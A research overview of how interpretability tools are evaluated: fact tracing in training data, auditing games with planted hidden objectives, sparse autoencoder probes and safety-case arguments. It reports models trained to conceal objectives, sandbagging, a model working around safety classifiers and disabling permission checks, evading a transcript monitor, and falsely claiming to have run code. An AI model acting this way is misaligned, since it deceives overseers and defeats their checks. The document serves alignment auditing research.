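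### Which training passages deserve the credit?

When a language model states a fact, a researcher might look for the training passages that state the same fact, or for the passages that made the model produce the answer. The two sets may differ. Causal tracing tries to locate the fact in the model's weights, which wouldn't identify either set.

The standard definition of a training example's influence is the change in the model's output if developers had trained it without that example. Retraining a large model once per example is impossible, so researchers estimate the effect from gradients, which show how each example would push the weights:

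influence ≈ (gradient for the query) · *H*⁻¹ (gradient for the training example)

Here *H* is the Hessian, which describes the curvature of the training loss, and the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to an 8-billion-parameter model and all of its pretraining text, 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. Its method, TrackStar, compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers, reduces the weight of components that many queries share, and scales the result to length 1 so that long passages don't dominate. The paper compares TrackStar with two search methods that don't use the model. BM25 searches for passages that share words with the query, giving more weight to rare words, and Gecko compares numerical representations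 of meaning.

For 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located, they scored the passages that each method ranked highest:

- **Mean reciprocal rank (MRR)** is the average of 1/rank for the first passage that states the fact. If those passages rank first, second and fourth for three facts, MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 = 0.58.
- **Recall@10** is the share of facts for which at least one of the top ten passages states the fact.
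- **Tail-patch** measures causal effect. Starting from the finished model, the researchers take one more training step on a single retrieved passage and record the change in the probability of the right answer. They average this over the top ten passages.

They ran the comparison on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences labeled with the facts stated in them, and on C4, the full pretraining text. For C4, they used another language model to check whether a passage stated the fact.

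| Method | MRR, Wikipedia | Recall@10, Wikipedia | Tail-patch, Wikipedia | MRR, C4 | Recall@10, C4 | Tail-patch, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 | +0.41% | 0.687 | 0.845 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.794 | +0.31% | 0.636 | 0.826 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.496 | +0.90% | 0.338 | 0.515 | +2.11% |

BM25 was best on C4 at finding passages that state the fact, while Gecko was slightly ahead on Wikipedia. TrackStar clearly had the best tail-patch scores on both. Even the Wikipedia sentences labelled as stating the fact raised the fact's probability by only 0.52%, less than the passages TrackStar retrieved.

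Each test favours the method that resembles it. Passages that state a fact usually repeat the names in the query, which helps BM25 find them. Tail-patch measures the effect of one training step, which the product of two gradients approximates. Because tail-patch applies that step to the finished model, a low score doesn't show that a passage was unimportant. The model may have learned the fact from it early in training and have little left to gain. Chang and colleagues used tail-patch because repeated pretraining was too expensive.

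### Influential passages that don't state the fact

Chang and colleagues examined the passages TrackStar ranked highest. For facts that appeared between 100 and 1,000 times in C4, close to 40% of the top passages stated the fact, and another 40% at least partly matched one of the names involved. Some of the others probably made a particular answer more likely in general, such as "English" for any question about languages. When the fact was where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed Addis Ababa from the name alone.

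Other passages supported the answer indirectly, as when a writer's birth in Amsterdam suggested that his native language was Dutch. But some were noise, such as the announcement for a gaming podcast that was the top passage for Cadillac's origin in Detroit.

Influence is especially useful when the model is wrong, because there may be no correct statement of its answer to search for. Chang and colleagues examined 1,592 wrong answers and found that TrackStar's top ten passages included one stating the model's answer in 28.5% of cases. Many of these answers were acceptable alternatives, such as calling Ricky Gervais an actor when the answer key had "comedian". More often, the passages matched only part of the query, which suggests that the model was guessing from incomplete information.

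TrackStar's MRR rose as models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters and as training progressed. Chang and colleagues take this to mean that better models rely more on passages that state the facts. Fitting the model and fitting the facts had become more similar goals, but they still differed, since even in the largest model the sentences that state the facts had less effect than the passages TrackStar chose.

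### Later tests with removed and planted facts

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence by retraining, which was feasible because their models were much smaller. They trained one model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that mentioned both names in a fact. They also removed sentences with only one of the names, unless that name was very common. Accuracy on facts with enough support in the text fell by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%, so many of the model's correct answers didn't depend on those sentences.

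The researchers then focused on the 261 facts that the model had learned only when the sentences were included. TrackStar was the best of three influence methods, but at most 26% of its top ten passages came from the relevant set. With K-FAC, which did nearly as well, 66% of the top passages mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. This supports Chang and colleagues' observation that partial matches rank highly, but it doesn't show that those matches taught the model the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that scaling gradients to length 1 gives too much weight to very short passages, such as a dateline from Buenos Aires.

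BM25 did worse than the best influence method on facts in this study. The main ranking subtracted each passage's score for a wrong answer from its score for the right one. For BM25, this subtraction cancels the words the two queries share and leaves only the answer's name, so any passage about France scores well for "Paris is in France". When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked passages for the right answer alone, BM25 improved substantially.

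*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reduced BM25's advantage differently, by paraphrasing text so that the query and its evidence shared fewer words. No method performed best on all of its tasks, which also included selecting training data and filtering out toxic examples.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used planted facts to find out why influence methods miss relevant passages. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on documents about invented functions, each returning a constant value. Only these documents could have taught the model the answers, so a method that missed them was wrong about both the model and the facts. BM25 did well because each function had a unique name. TRAK, an older influence method, found about 90% of the right documents when there was one per function but less than 10% when there were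 fifty. TrackStar's recall stayed below 35%.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the usual training loss. If the model gives a word the probability *p*, then

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − *p*) × gradient of the log-odds loss

where the log-odds loss is −ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. Once the model has learned a fact, it predicts the crucial word with a probability close to 1, so that word's gradient nearly vanishes. At *p* = 0.99 only 1% of the log-odds gradient remains, compared with 50% for an irrelevant word at *p* = 0.5. Averaging over a whole document then buries the crucial word among irrelevant ones. Switching to the log-odds loss and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised recall by 35 percentage points for TrackStar and by up to 72 for other methods.

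Some of the gap that earlier work found between influential passages and fact-stating passages may therefore come from errors in estimating influence. Chang and colleagues' tail-patch results still show that a passage can raise an answer's probability without stating the answer, but they don't show that TrackStar found the most influential passages.

Yu and colleagues also tested the new loss on an existing set of real facts by removing the highest-ranked training documents and retraining the model. Accuracy on the facts fell by 8% with TRAK's original ranking and by 40% when TRAK used the log-odds loss, so the documents ranked highest under the new loss mattered much more to what the model learned.

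## Do tools that score well help people find faults in a model?

Tests of training-data attribution begin with a specific question, such as which documents taught a model a fact. Someone checking a new model for faults usually doesn't know what to ask. To find out whether a tool helps with this vaguer task, researchers plant a fault in a model, give the model to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and count correct diagnoses:

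uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

These tests again check answers against faults planted in the model, but the score now measures the tool and the auditor together. A tool can greatly improve an auditor's results without describing the model's mechanism, or be accurate and not improve them at all because nobody knows how to use its output.

### A model with a hidden objective

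Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. They based the planted fault on a real weakness in how developers train chatbots. A reward model, which imitates human ratings, scores the chatbot's answers during training, and the chatbot may learn to exploit the reward model's errors instead of giving people what they want. Marks and colleagues made a version of Claude that did this as a hidden objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the three stages of training:

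1. The model learns from invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes.
2. It practises exploiting most of these biases. Researchers hold back a few to check whether it will exploit biases it has only read about.
3. It learns to resist attempts to make it reveal the objective.

The replica, built on Llama 3.3 70B, also came to exploit the held-back biases more, which suggests that it learned a general objective and not just a list of habits. One of the invented biases was strongly against answers that admit to flaws in training, so concealing those flaws also served the objective.

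Four teams investigated the original model. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the three teams that had the model's weights and samples of its training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not.

One technique that exposed the objective was to make the model write the user's next message. Training had taught the model to hide the objective only when it wrote as the assistant, and 1.2% of these user messages revealed information about the biases. Having the model continue a third-person text about the assistant worked in 11.4% of samples. Another technique used sparse autoencoders, which had units that activated in connection with the objective even on innocuous questions.

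The game shows that auditors with enough access can find a well-hidden fault, but the three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so we can't tell how much interpretability contributed. The sparse autoencoder's training data also included the planted documents, so it had a good chance to form units for their contents. A developer could likewise train one on its own training data, but an outside auditor usually could not.

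Sheshadri and colleagues therefore tried an autoencoder that was not trained on the documents. One of the twenty most active units responded when the replica added needless decimal places, recommended films or quoted the populations of countries, all behaviours that exploited planted biases. In the original Llama model, the same unit responds mainly to technical text, including chemistry. An auditor who didn't know the answer might well have overlooked it, and the researchers are unsure whether it would have helped. Both sampling tricks failed almost completely on the replica.

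Human teams can play a game only once, so Anthropic later had AI agents replay it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of runs, and that pooling findings from many parallel agents raised this to 42%. If runs were independent, four of them would have about a 43% chance of including a correct answer (1 − 0.87⁴), so the agents probably shared the same wrong ideas or the pooling step missed the right one. Interpretability tools and a search through the training data were both key to winning. However, Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agents, so the rates may not carry over to other models.

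### Fifty-six faulty models

A single planted fault can't show which tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or praising only researchers from Anthropic. They planted the behaviour in each model using either conversations that demonstrate it or invented documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, either by having it imitate evasive answers or, more harshly, by also penalising confessions.

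The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It can always chat with the faulty model, and in most conditions it gets one extra tool. At the end it submits ten guesses and succeeds if any of them describes the hidden behaviour. Each tool gets 16 runs on each model, or 896 in total.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
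| Sampling the user's messages with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues plain text outside the chat format, and prefilling makes its answer start with chosen words. In the three best conditions, a helper model writes up to a hundred varied prompts at a time and returns all the results. Without the helper, the same three techniques succeeded 34.5% to 35.0% of the time, no better than chat alone.

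None of the three best tools uses the model's internals. The five tools that do raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models with the harsher training, these tools lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points. Neither sparse autoencoders nor the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations directly into predicted words, helped much on any type of model.

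The averages hide some successes. On one version of a model with a hidden scepticism about AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose active units pointed to AI governance. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, but in 15 with each of two tools that had a helper model.

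### Good evidence that the agent didn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. In one test, a language model read all of the tool's output at once and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. In the other, a judge given the hidden behaviour decided whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on these tests but did not help the agent, a difference the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

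Part of the reason is that agents neglected their tools. In two-thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never used it. Other tools diverted the agent from things it would have found without them. With Petri's summaries, it identified one model's deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but identified another model's strong views about animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

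The agent also misread good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed active units for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded by asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A judge who knows about the cheating can easily connect those units to it, but for an auditor they are one clue among many, and programming formats are not suspicious in themselves. A test that tells the judge what the fault is therefore leaves out much of the auditor's work.

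The two measurements don't fully isolate this effect. The standalone test of the sparse autoencoder used one prompt, while the agent received results from fifty. A more capable agent might also make better use of the same evidence, so the size of the gap partly depends on the agent used, Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Reconstruction and usefulness

Researchers usually score a sparse autoencoder on how well it reconstructs activations, a form of output match. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) instead tests whether autoencoders improve probes on 113 yes/no tasks, such as telling whether a headline made the front page. An ordinary probe uses the raw activations, while the paper's autoencoder probes use only the 16 or 128 autoencoder units whose average activity differs most between the two classes. If those units correspond to real concepts, they should make it easier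 for a probe to learn from few or unreliable examples.

For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method that did best on validation data, first from ordinary methods alone and then from ordinary methods plus autoencoder probes. With plenty of data, they picked an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks when those probes were included, and average test performance fell slightly. Autoencoder probes also gave no average improvement when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced, or in a direct comparison on mislabelled data.

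One unit, for the phrase "living room", failed on French text because it did not respond to the French phrase. Its AUROC was 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 when the researchers translated those sentences into French.

Reconstruction was a poor guide to progress on these tasks. Several newer types of autoencoder had aimed for better reconstruction at a given level of sparsity. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that probing performance rose slightly with publication date, but the trend was not statistically significant. However, autoencoders with more active units, which usually reconstruct better, also gave better probes.

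Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025 on a task closer to safety. They trained probes to detect harmful requests and tested them on new datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC above 0.999 even on these new datasets. Probes restricted to about twenty autoencoder units fitted the training data but did clearly worse on the new prompts.

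They also measured what imperfect reconstruction costs, by training a linear probe on the autoencoder's copy of the activations:

| Autoencoder | Performance lost on familiar prompts | Performance lost on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The information missing from the autoencoder's copy made little difference until the prompts changed. A probe on the copy still performed well in absolute terms, but someone who tested the autoencoder only on familiar prompts would have missed most of the loss.

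A simple average of how easily people can understand each unit can be misleading. Smith and colleagues imagine an autoencoder in which a few incomprehensible units do all the reconstruction, while a huge number of others each respond to one specific pair of words. Reconstruction would be perfect and the average unit would be easy to understand, but the autoencoder would explain almost nothing. They recommend weighting each unit by how often it is active, which would lower this autoencoder's score. When they changed the training to discourage units that are active very often, reconstruction got slightly worse, but interpretability weighted this way stayed the same or improved.

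They gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and did not expect transcoders to be a breakthrough either. Their probing results alone would not have convinced them to do this. They gave more weight to how rarely anyone had found a task on which autoencoders clearly beat simpler methods.

### Steering against prompting

An auditor may also want to change a model's behaviour, either to test a hypothesis or to correct a fault. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of making two Gemma 2 models bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, whether it follows the user's instruction and whether it is fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean:

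score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the score zero, so a method can't succeed by repeating the concept endlessly.

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders did worse than adding the difference between average activations with and without the concept. They also did worse than this method at detecting concepts in text.

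The comparison favoured autoencoders in one way, because the concepts came from their own lists of labelled units, which guaranteed that a supposedly matching unit existed. It also put them at a disadvantage, because an automatic procedure wrote the labels. An autoencoder could lose because of a wrong label, while its rivals could learn each concept from labelled examples. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead used supervision to select and label the units, and autoencoders then came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights. Much of the poor result in *AxBench* may therefore have come from how the units were chosen and labelled rather than from the units themselves. However, the improvement depends on supervision, which removes some of the appeal of a method that finds concepts without being told what to look for.

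### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Prompts and ordinary probes require someone to name the concept first, so comparisons on known concepts may miss what sparse autoencoders are good for. For example, Smith and colleagues found that one of the best autoencoder units for separating harmful from harmless requests seemed to detect question marks, and they realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and similar clues before the main comparison, which probably helped the ordinary probes too.

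Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found that an autoencoder unit responding to full stops was surprisingly good at separating AI-written from human text, because the AI texts in the dataset more often ended with one. But they could reach the same conclusion by running an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and looking at where it responded most. The autoencoder's advantage was convenience, since its units already had public descriptions.

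AuditBench tests discovery more directly because nobody tells the agent what to look for, and sparse autoencoders helped little there. They looked more promising in the original game, but the autoencoder used there had been trained on the planted documents. Discovery is a plausible use for these tools, but the evidence so far is mostly individual cases. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion post on the probing experiments, also leaves open whether better autoencoders will be more useful.

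### How realistic are planted faults?

A planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, whereas a fault that develops during ordinary training may be more diffuse. The way a fault is planted can also favour particular tools. Text completion with a helper found 86.6% of the behaviours in models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. These models had learned to produce text describing their own faults, which is what text completion elicits. Most natural faults do not come with documents describing them.

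A planted fault can also be harder to find, because researchers can train a model directly to hide it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a game in which auditors could not reliably distinguish harmless decoys from models that hid their abilities.

Sometimes a model with planted faults also has faults that nobody intended. Sheshadri and colleagues checked 11,060 transcripts of their investigations and found that the model had invented the user's next message in about a fifth of them. They traced this to an error in the data for the harsher training, corrected it, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Before the correction, an auditor who reported the invented messages would have got no credit for finding a real fault.

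The intended fault may also be too weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026) checked 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. To pass, a model had to show its intended behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the lower end of the confidence interval for its lead over the unmodified model had to exceed 20 percentage points. Only seven passed. The models tested were built on the smaller Qwen3-14B, so the finding doesn't directly undermine the main results on Llama, but it shows that a tool can fail because there is little to find. The paper's own method, based on fine-tuning a limited set of parameters, worked on all seven models that passed.

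Every model in AuditBench has a planted fault, so the benchmark also can't measure how often an auditor would raise a false alarm about a sound model. Anyone citing an audit in a safety case would need that figure too. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested two harmless models alongside three saboteurs. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model, though the saboteurs had not learned to hide their actions.

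Nobody has established that a tool that does well at finding planted faults will also do well at finding natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which measures how much a tool helps an agent predict a model's behaviour, calls this unclear. The best evidence comes from audits of real models, such as the one that traced Claude's unexpected Russian answers to faulty training examples. These audits show that a tool can find natural faults, but not how many it misses, because nobody has a full list of the model's faults to check against.

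### Useful without being accurate

Smith and colleagues argue that a tool could help people debug failures or detect deception even if it only approximates the model's computation. An auditor mainly needs a hypothesis worth testing. In an extreme example, making a model write the user's next message sometimes reveals the model's secret without explaining the mechanism at all.

Natural language autoencoders, the newer tools that describe activations in English, do help find faults in a model. Their descriptions contain many false claims, yet Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents using these tools outperformed the baselines at investigating an intentionally misaligned model, and could succeed even without its training data. MindStudio's *Anthropic's NLA Auditor Experiment* gives success rates of 12% to 15% with the tool and under 3% without it, which is still low in absolute terms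 but at least a fourfold improvement.

An auditor can discard a false description after asking the model a few questions, but checking each description takes time. In AuditBench, steering models towards honesty made them report faults they did not have, and the auditing agent spent so much effort on these false reports that it did worse than with no tool.

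## What can each kind of score support in a safety argument?

A tool that is often wrong can still be useful to an auditor, who loses only time on a false lead. It is less suitable for a developer deciding whether to release a model, because other people will rely on that decision.

A safety case consists of a claim, some evidence, and an argument that connects them. The claim might be that a customer-support model will not reveal one customer's data to another, and the evidence might be 10,000 test conversations without a leak. The argument has to include assumptions that the test did not check, such as that real customers behave like the testers. A defeater is a fact that would invalidate the argument even if all the measurements were correct, such as a data-extraction trick that no tester tried.

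*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) discusses the first safety case in which a leading AI developer addressed misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic spent six months on it, drew on information from hundreds of people, and produced a 60-page report on Claude Opus 4 covering nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. Interpretability could support several different claims in such a report, and a score that is good evidence for one claim can be irrelevant to another.

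### Predicting the model on familiar inputs

The most modest claim is that an extracted account predicts the model's outputs on inputs like those tested. Output match is direct evidence for or against this claim, whether or not the account follows the model's steps.

Suppose a simplified copy gives the same answer as the model on 3,000 of 3,000 prompts, drawn at random from the developer's logs. If the true mismatch rate is *p*, the chance of a perfect score is

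(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

This drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.1%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the mismatch rate on prompts like these is at most about 0.1%. The 95% describes the method, in that a perfect score would turn up less than one time in twenty if the true rate were above 0.1%. For a perfect score on *n* prompts, the upper limit on the mismatch rate is roughly 3/*n*.

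The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent and that the researchers chose the copy before drawing the prompts. If they tried forty copies on the same prompts and kept the one with no mismatches, they would need new prompts to get a valid bound. The claim also assumes that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the logs, so it would no longer hold if people changed how they use the model.

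The bound doesn't cover other inputs. Suppose the model behaves differently whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, which occurs once in a million prompts. A random sample of 3,000 prompts would have only a 0.3% chance of including the phrase. Even on ordinary traffic, a mismatch rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 mismatches per million prompts, and they may well occur where the model makes mistakes, as they did with the IOI circuits.

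Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, describes a search for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous abilities. A grader model read 500 random transcripts from tests related to chemical and biological weapons and 300 from cybersecurity tests, and rated none above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. By the same arithmetic, the grader would rate at most about 0.6% of all transcripts in the first group and 1% in the second above that score. These limits don't apply to the share of transcripts that contain sandbagging, because the grader might miss deliberate failures that look genuine.

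### Tying a behaviour to a part

A developer might claim that a particular set of components drives a dangerous behaviour, for instance a habit of writing code with security holes. The relevant score is causal effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, splits it into three measures, where *M* is how strongly the model shows the behaviour:

- necessity = 1 − *M*(part ablated) / *M*(full model)
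- sufficiency = *M*(everything else ablated) / *M*(full model)
- specificity = |effect on the target behaviour| / sum of |effects| on the target and on control behaviours

Suppose the model writes insecure code on 80% of test tasks. Ablating the part lowers this to 20%, and keeping normal signals only in the part gives 60%. Necessity is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75 and sufficiency is 60/80 = 0.75. If the ablation also shifts each of two control behaviours by 10 points, specificity is the 60-point drop divided by the total shift, or 60 / (60 + 10 + 10) = 0.75. With ten such controls it would be 60/160 = 0.375, so a specificity score means little without the list of controls.

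Averages can also hide a second route to the behaviour. In this example, the ablation may have stopped the behaviour completely on most tasks and had no effect on the rest. The survey recommends also reporting coverage, the share of inputs on which the ablation has at least a chosen minimum effect.

The claim assumes that the ablation did not push the rest of the model into a state it would never reach in normal use, because that disruption might itself have caused the change. The claim would fail if ablating random parts of the same size had the same effect. It would also fail if patching a larger component that contains the part had no effect, as happened with the direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2.

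Developers usually want to go further and say that the model is safe once they have removed the part, which is a claim about everything they left in. A high necessity score doesn't rule out that the behaviour will return, as the forgotten email addresses did in Boglioni and colleagues' unlearning tests.

### Catching a stated share of bad cases

A monitor, such as a probe that reads activations while the model runs, raises an alarm when it detects something bad. Its recall is the share of bad cases that set off the alarm. Researchers need labelled bad cases to calculate it, so recall measures world correctness, or agreement with planted ground truth if they created the cases themselves.

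Suppose a monitor has a recall of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%, and one case in 10,000 is bad. On average, a million cases will turn out as follows:

| | Bad | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| No alarm | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. This is consistent with the claim that the monitor catches 95% of bad cases, but it may defeat a safety case that relies on the monitor, because a reviewer has to read roughly 106 alarms to find each bad case and may stop paying attention. To make half of the alarms real at the same recall, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate to just under 0.01%.

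A high AUROC doesn't remove this problem. Even at 0.999, roughly what Google DeepMind's probe for harmful requests achieved, a bad case would still rank, on average, below about 1,000 of every million harmless cases.

One bad case in 10,000 is a reasonable assumption. In internal use, Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or starting subagents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That rate includes only detected cases, so if the monitoring caught half of them, the real rate would be twice as high.

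The recall figure may be uncertain. If researchers have only 20 bad cases and the monitor catches 19, the estimate is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 75% to 99.9%. Bad cases are often scarce, so intervals this wide are common. More importantly, the claim assumes that the labels are right and that future bad cases will resemble the labelled ones. For strategic deception, nobody has labels that would justify the first assumption.

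The second assumption would fail if the model tried to evade the monitor. Anthropic tested this with a monitor that reads transcripts rather than activations, after searching for the prompts that made evasion most successful. When instructed to complete a harmful side task unnoticed, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 16% to 17% of attempts if the monitor could see its reasoning, and in about 25% if the monitor could not. Recall measured on cases without attempted evasion would not apply here.

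### Ruling out a hidden aim

People most want interpretability to show that a model has no hidden aim and will behave safely in new conditions. None of the usual scores directly supports that claim. A model with a hidden aim may give the same outputs as a sound one until the conditions change, so output match on familiar inputs doesn't distinguish the two. Causal effect scores measure parts of the model that someone has already picked out. A probe that finds no deception is reassuring only to the extent that it would have found deception if there were any.

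Mechanism match is the most relevant score. If researchers knew the steps a model carries out, they could work out what it would do in conditions they had never tested. Their account would have to be complete, because the aim could lie in whatever it leaves out. They would also need to recognise the aim when they saw it, which the auditing agent in AuditBench failed to do with the evidence about programming contests. On real language models, they would have no answer key for scoring mechanism match.

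An audit that finds nothing still counts for something, and its weight depends on how often the audit would have missed an aim that was there:

chance of a hidden aim after a clean audit = *h* × *m* / (*h* × *m* + 1 − *h*)

Here *h* is the chance of a hidden aim before the audit and *m* is the miss rate, and the formula assumes that the audit never raises a false alarm. A single agent in Anthropic's replay of the auditing game had a miss rate of 87%, so if *h* were 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, a clean result would lower the chance to 8.8%. Pooling many agents cut the miss rate to 58%, which would lower the chance to 6%. An audit that detected 99% of hidden aims would lower it to 0.1%. Nobody can do this calculation with real numbers for natural aims, because their miss rate is unknown.

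Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* makes a claim of this kind, that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Four weaker claims support it. The alignment assessment and experience with earlier models each suggest that such misalignment is unlikely. Experience with deliberately adversarial training processes suggests that it is somewhat unlikely, as does an examination of the training that produced these models.

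Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they would fail in different circumstances, but these four might fail together. If a model could conceal an aim from the assessment, earlier models might have done so too, and the good experience with them would then be weaker evidence. Among the report's limitations, Anthropic lists several problems that could undermine this argument, including that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes, that they may have stronger covert abilities, and that relevant tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

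### Five dimensions of evidence

*Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes that researchers score every interpretability method on five dimensions:

- **Attribution faithfulness:** whether the importance that a method assigns to each component matches the effect of intervening on that component. This is yet another meaning of "faithful", and here it concerns causal effect.
- **Completeness:** how much of the behaviour the account covers, which researchers measure mostly by output match or reconstruction.
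- **Stability:** whether the result survives a change of random seed, settings or wording.
- **Causal validity:** necessity, sufficiency and specificity.
- **Human interpretability:** whether people predict or repair the model better with the explanation than without it.

Barez and colleagues want researchers to report all five scores, along with failures and simple baselines, because otherwise a paper can present only the score that came out well.

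Stability is a useful addition to the measures in the earlier sections. Retraining a transcoder with a new random seed doesn't change the model being explained, so if the explanation changes, at least one version is wrong or incomplete. If the explanation stays the same, that is weaker evidence that it is right. The cross-layer transcoders learned their shortcut because training rewarded it, and training would still reward it with a new seed.

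None of the survey's metrics compares a readout with facts outside the model, so a developer who relies on a monitor would also have to measure its recall and false alarm rate. The metrics also measure mechanism match only indirectly, through interventions. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that any threshold for success may lack a theoretical basis, which is awkward for a safety case, where somebody has to decide whether a necessity score of 0.75 is enough.

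The survey lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as one of the risks of interpretability. The published IOI circuit is a harmless example of partial understanding, since it misses most of the model's errors. In a safety case, the missing errors could be the main thing the argument needs to account for.

The survey also lists proxy fidelity as an open problem. Interpretability researchers use proxies at several stages: a transcoder replaces a layer, a planted fault replaces a natural one, and a small model replaces a large one. A good result on a proxy applies to what it replaces only if the two are alike in the respect that matters, and an argument that relies on three proxies has to assume this for each of them.

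### What the system cards use interpretability for

Developers once expected more from interpretability methods. Anthropic's 2023 policy on scaling up its models suggested that future safety measures might include using interpretability to show mechanistically that a model was unlikely to engage in certain catastrophic behaviours. In 2024, Roger Grosse of Anthropic sketched three possible components of a safety case for more capable models, based on interpretability, controlling what the model can do, and analysing the incentives in its training, but wrote that none of them fully dealt with the risk of sabotage.

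In more recent documents, interpretability mostly helps to check other evidence, which is a much smaller role than showing that a model has good aims. In one risk report, Anthropic lists "exploratory interpretability investigations" under the claim that the model could not undermine its alignment assessment, next to tests of the model's ability to commit sabotage and exercises with deliberately faulty models. Another Anthropic report lists them with the same kinds of evidence.

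The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the details of one such investigation. Anthropic wanted to learn about the model's intentions without having to trust its written reasoning:

1. The team took transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model.
2. An investigator based on Claude read each transcript along with the output of a natural language autoencoder, and looked for places where the internal state seemed to differ from what the model wrote.
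3. Claude grouped the findings into patterns and humans reviewed them. A five-point scale recorded how informative each decoded state was about the model's motives.

In one unflattering pattern, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model believed it was in a fake environment where it could take an unauthorised action, and it took the action. In another, the model broke a rule, apparently recognised that this was wrong, and described the action as routine. Anthropic concluded that the patterns resembled those in earlier models and that none indicated a significant misalignment concern.

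In one example, the model was in a chat session with no way to run code. It rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game, produced two strategies and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". The descriptions of its activations at that point included the statement that it "never actually ran it in the session". Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model knew it was making the result up.

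Anyone can confirm from the transcript that the description is right about the world, but it is much harder to confirm that it is right about what the model registered. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that a system that puts activations into words may reconstruct the original text from them and then draw its own conclusions, and cites recent studies that found this problem to be severe and widespread. Here, the activations could easily have encoded that the session had no tools and that the model was reporting test runs. From those two facts, the autoencoder could have inferred that the test runs were fabricated, whether or not the model had made the same inference.

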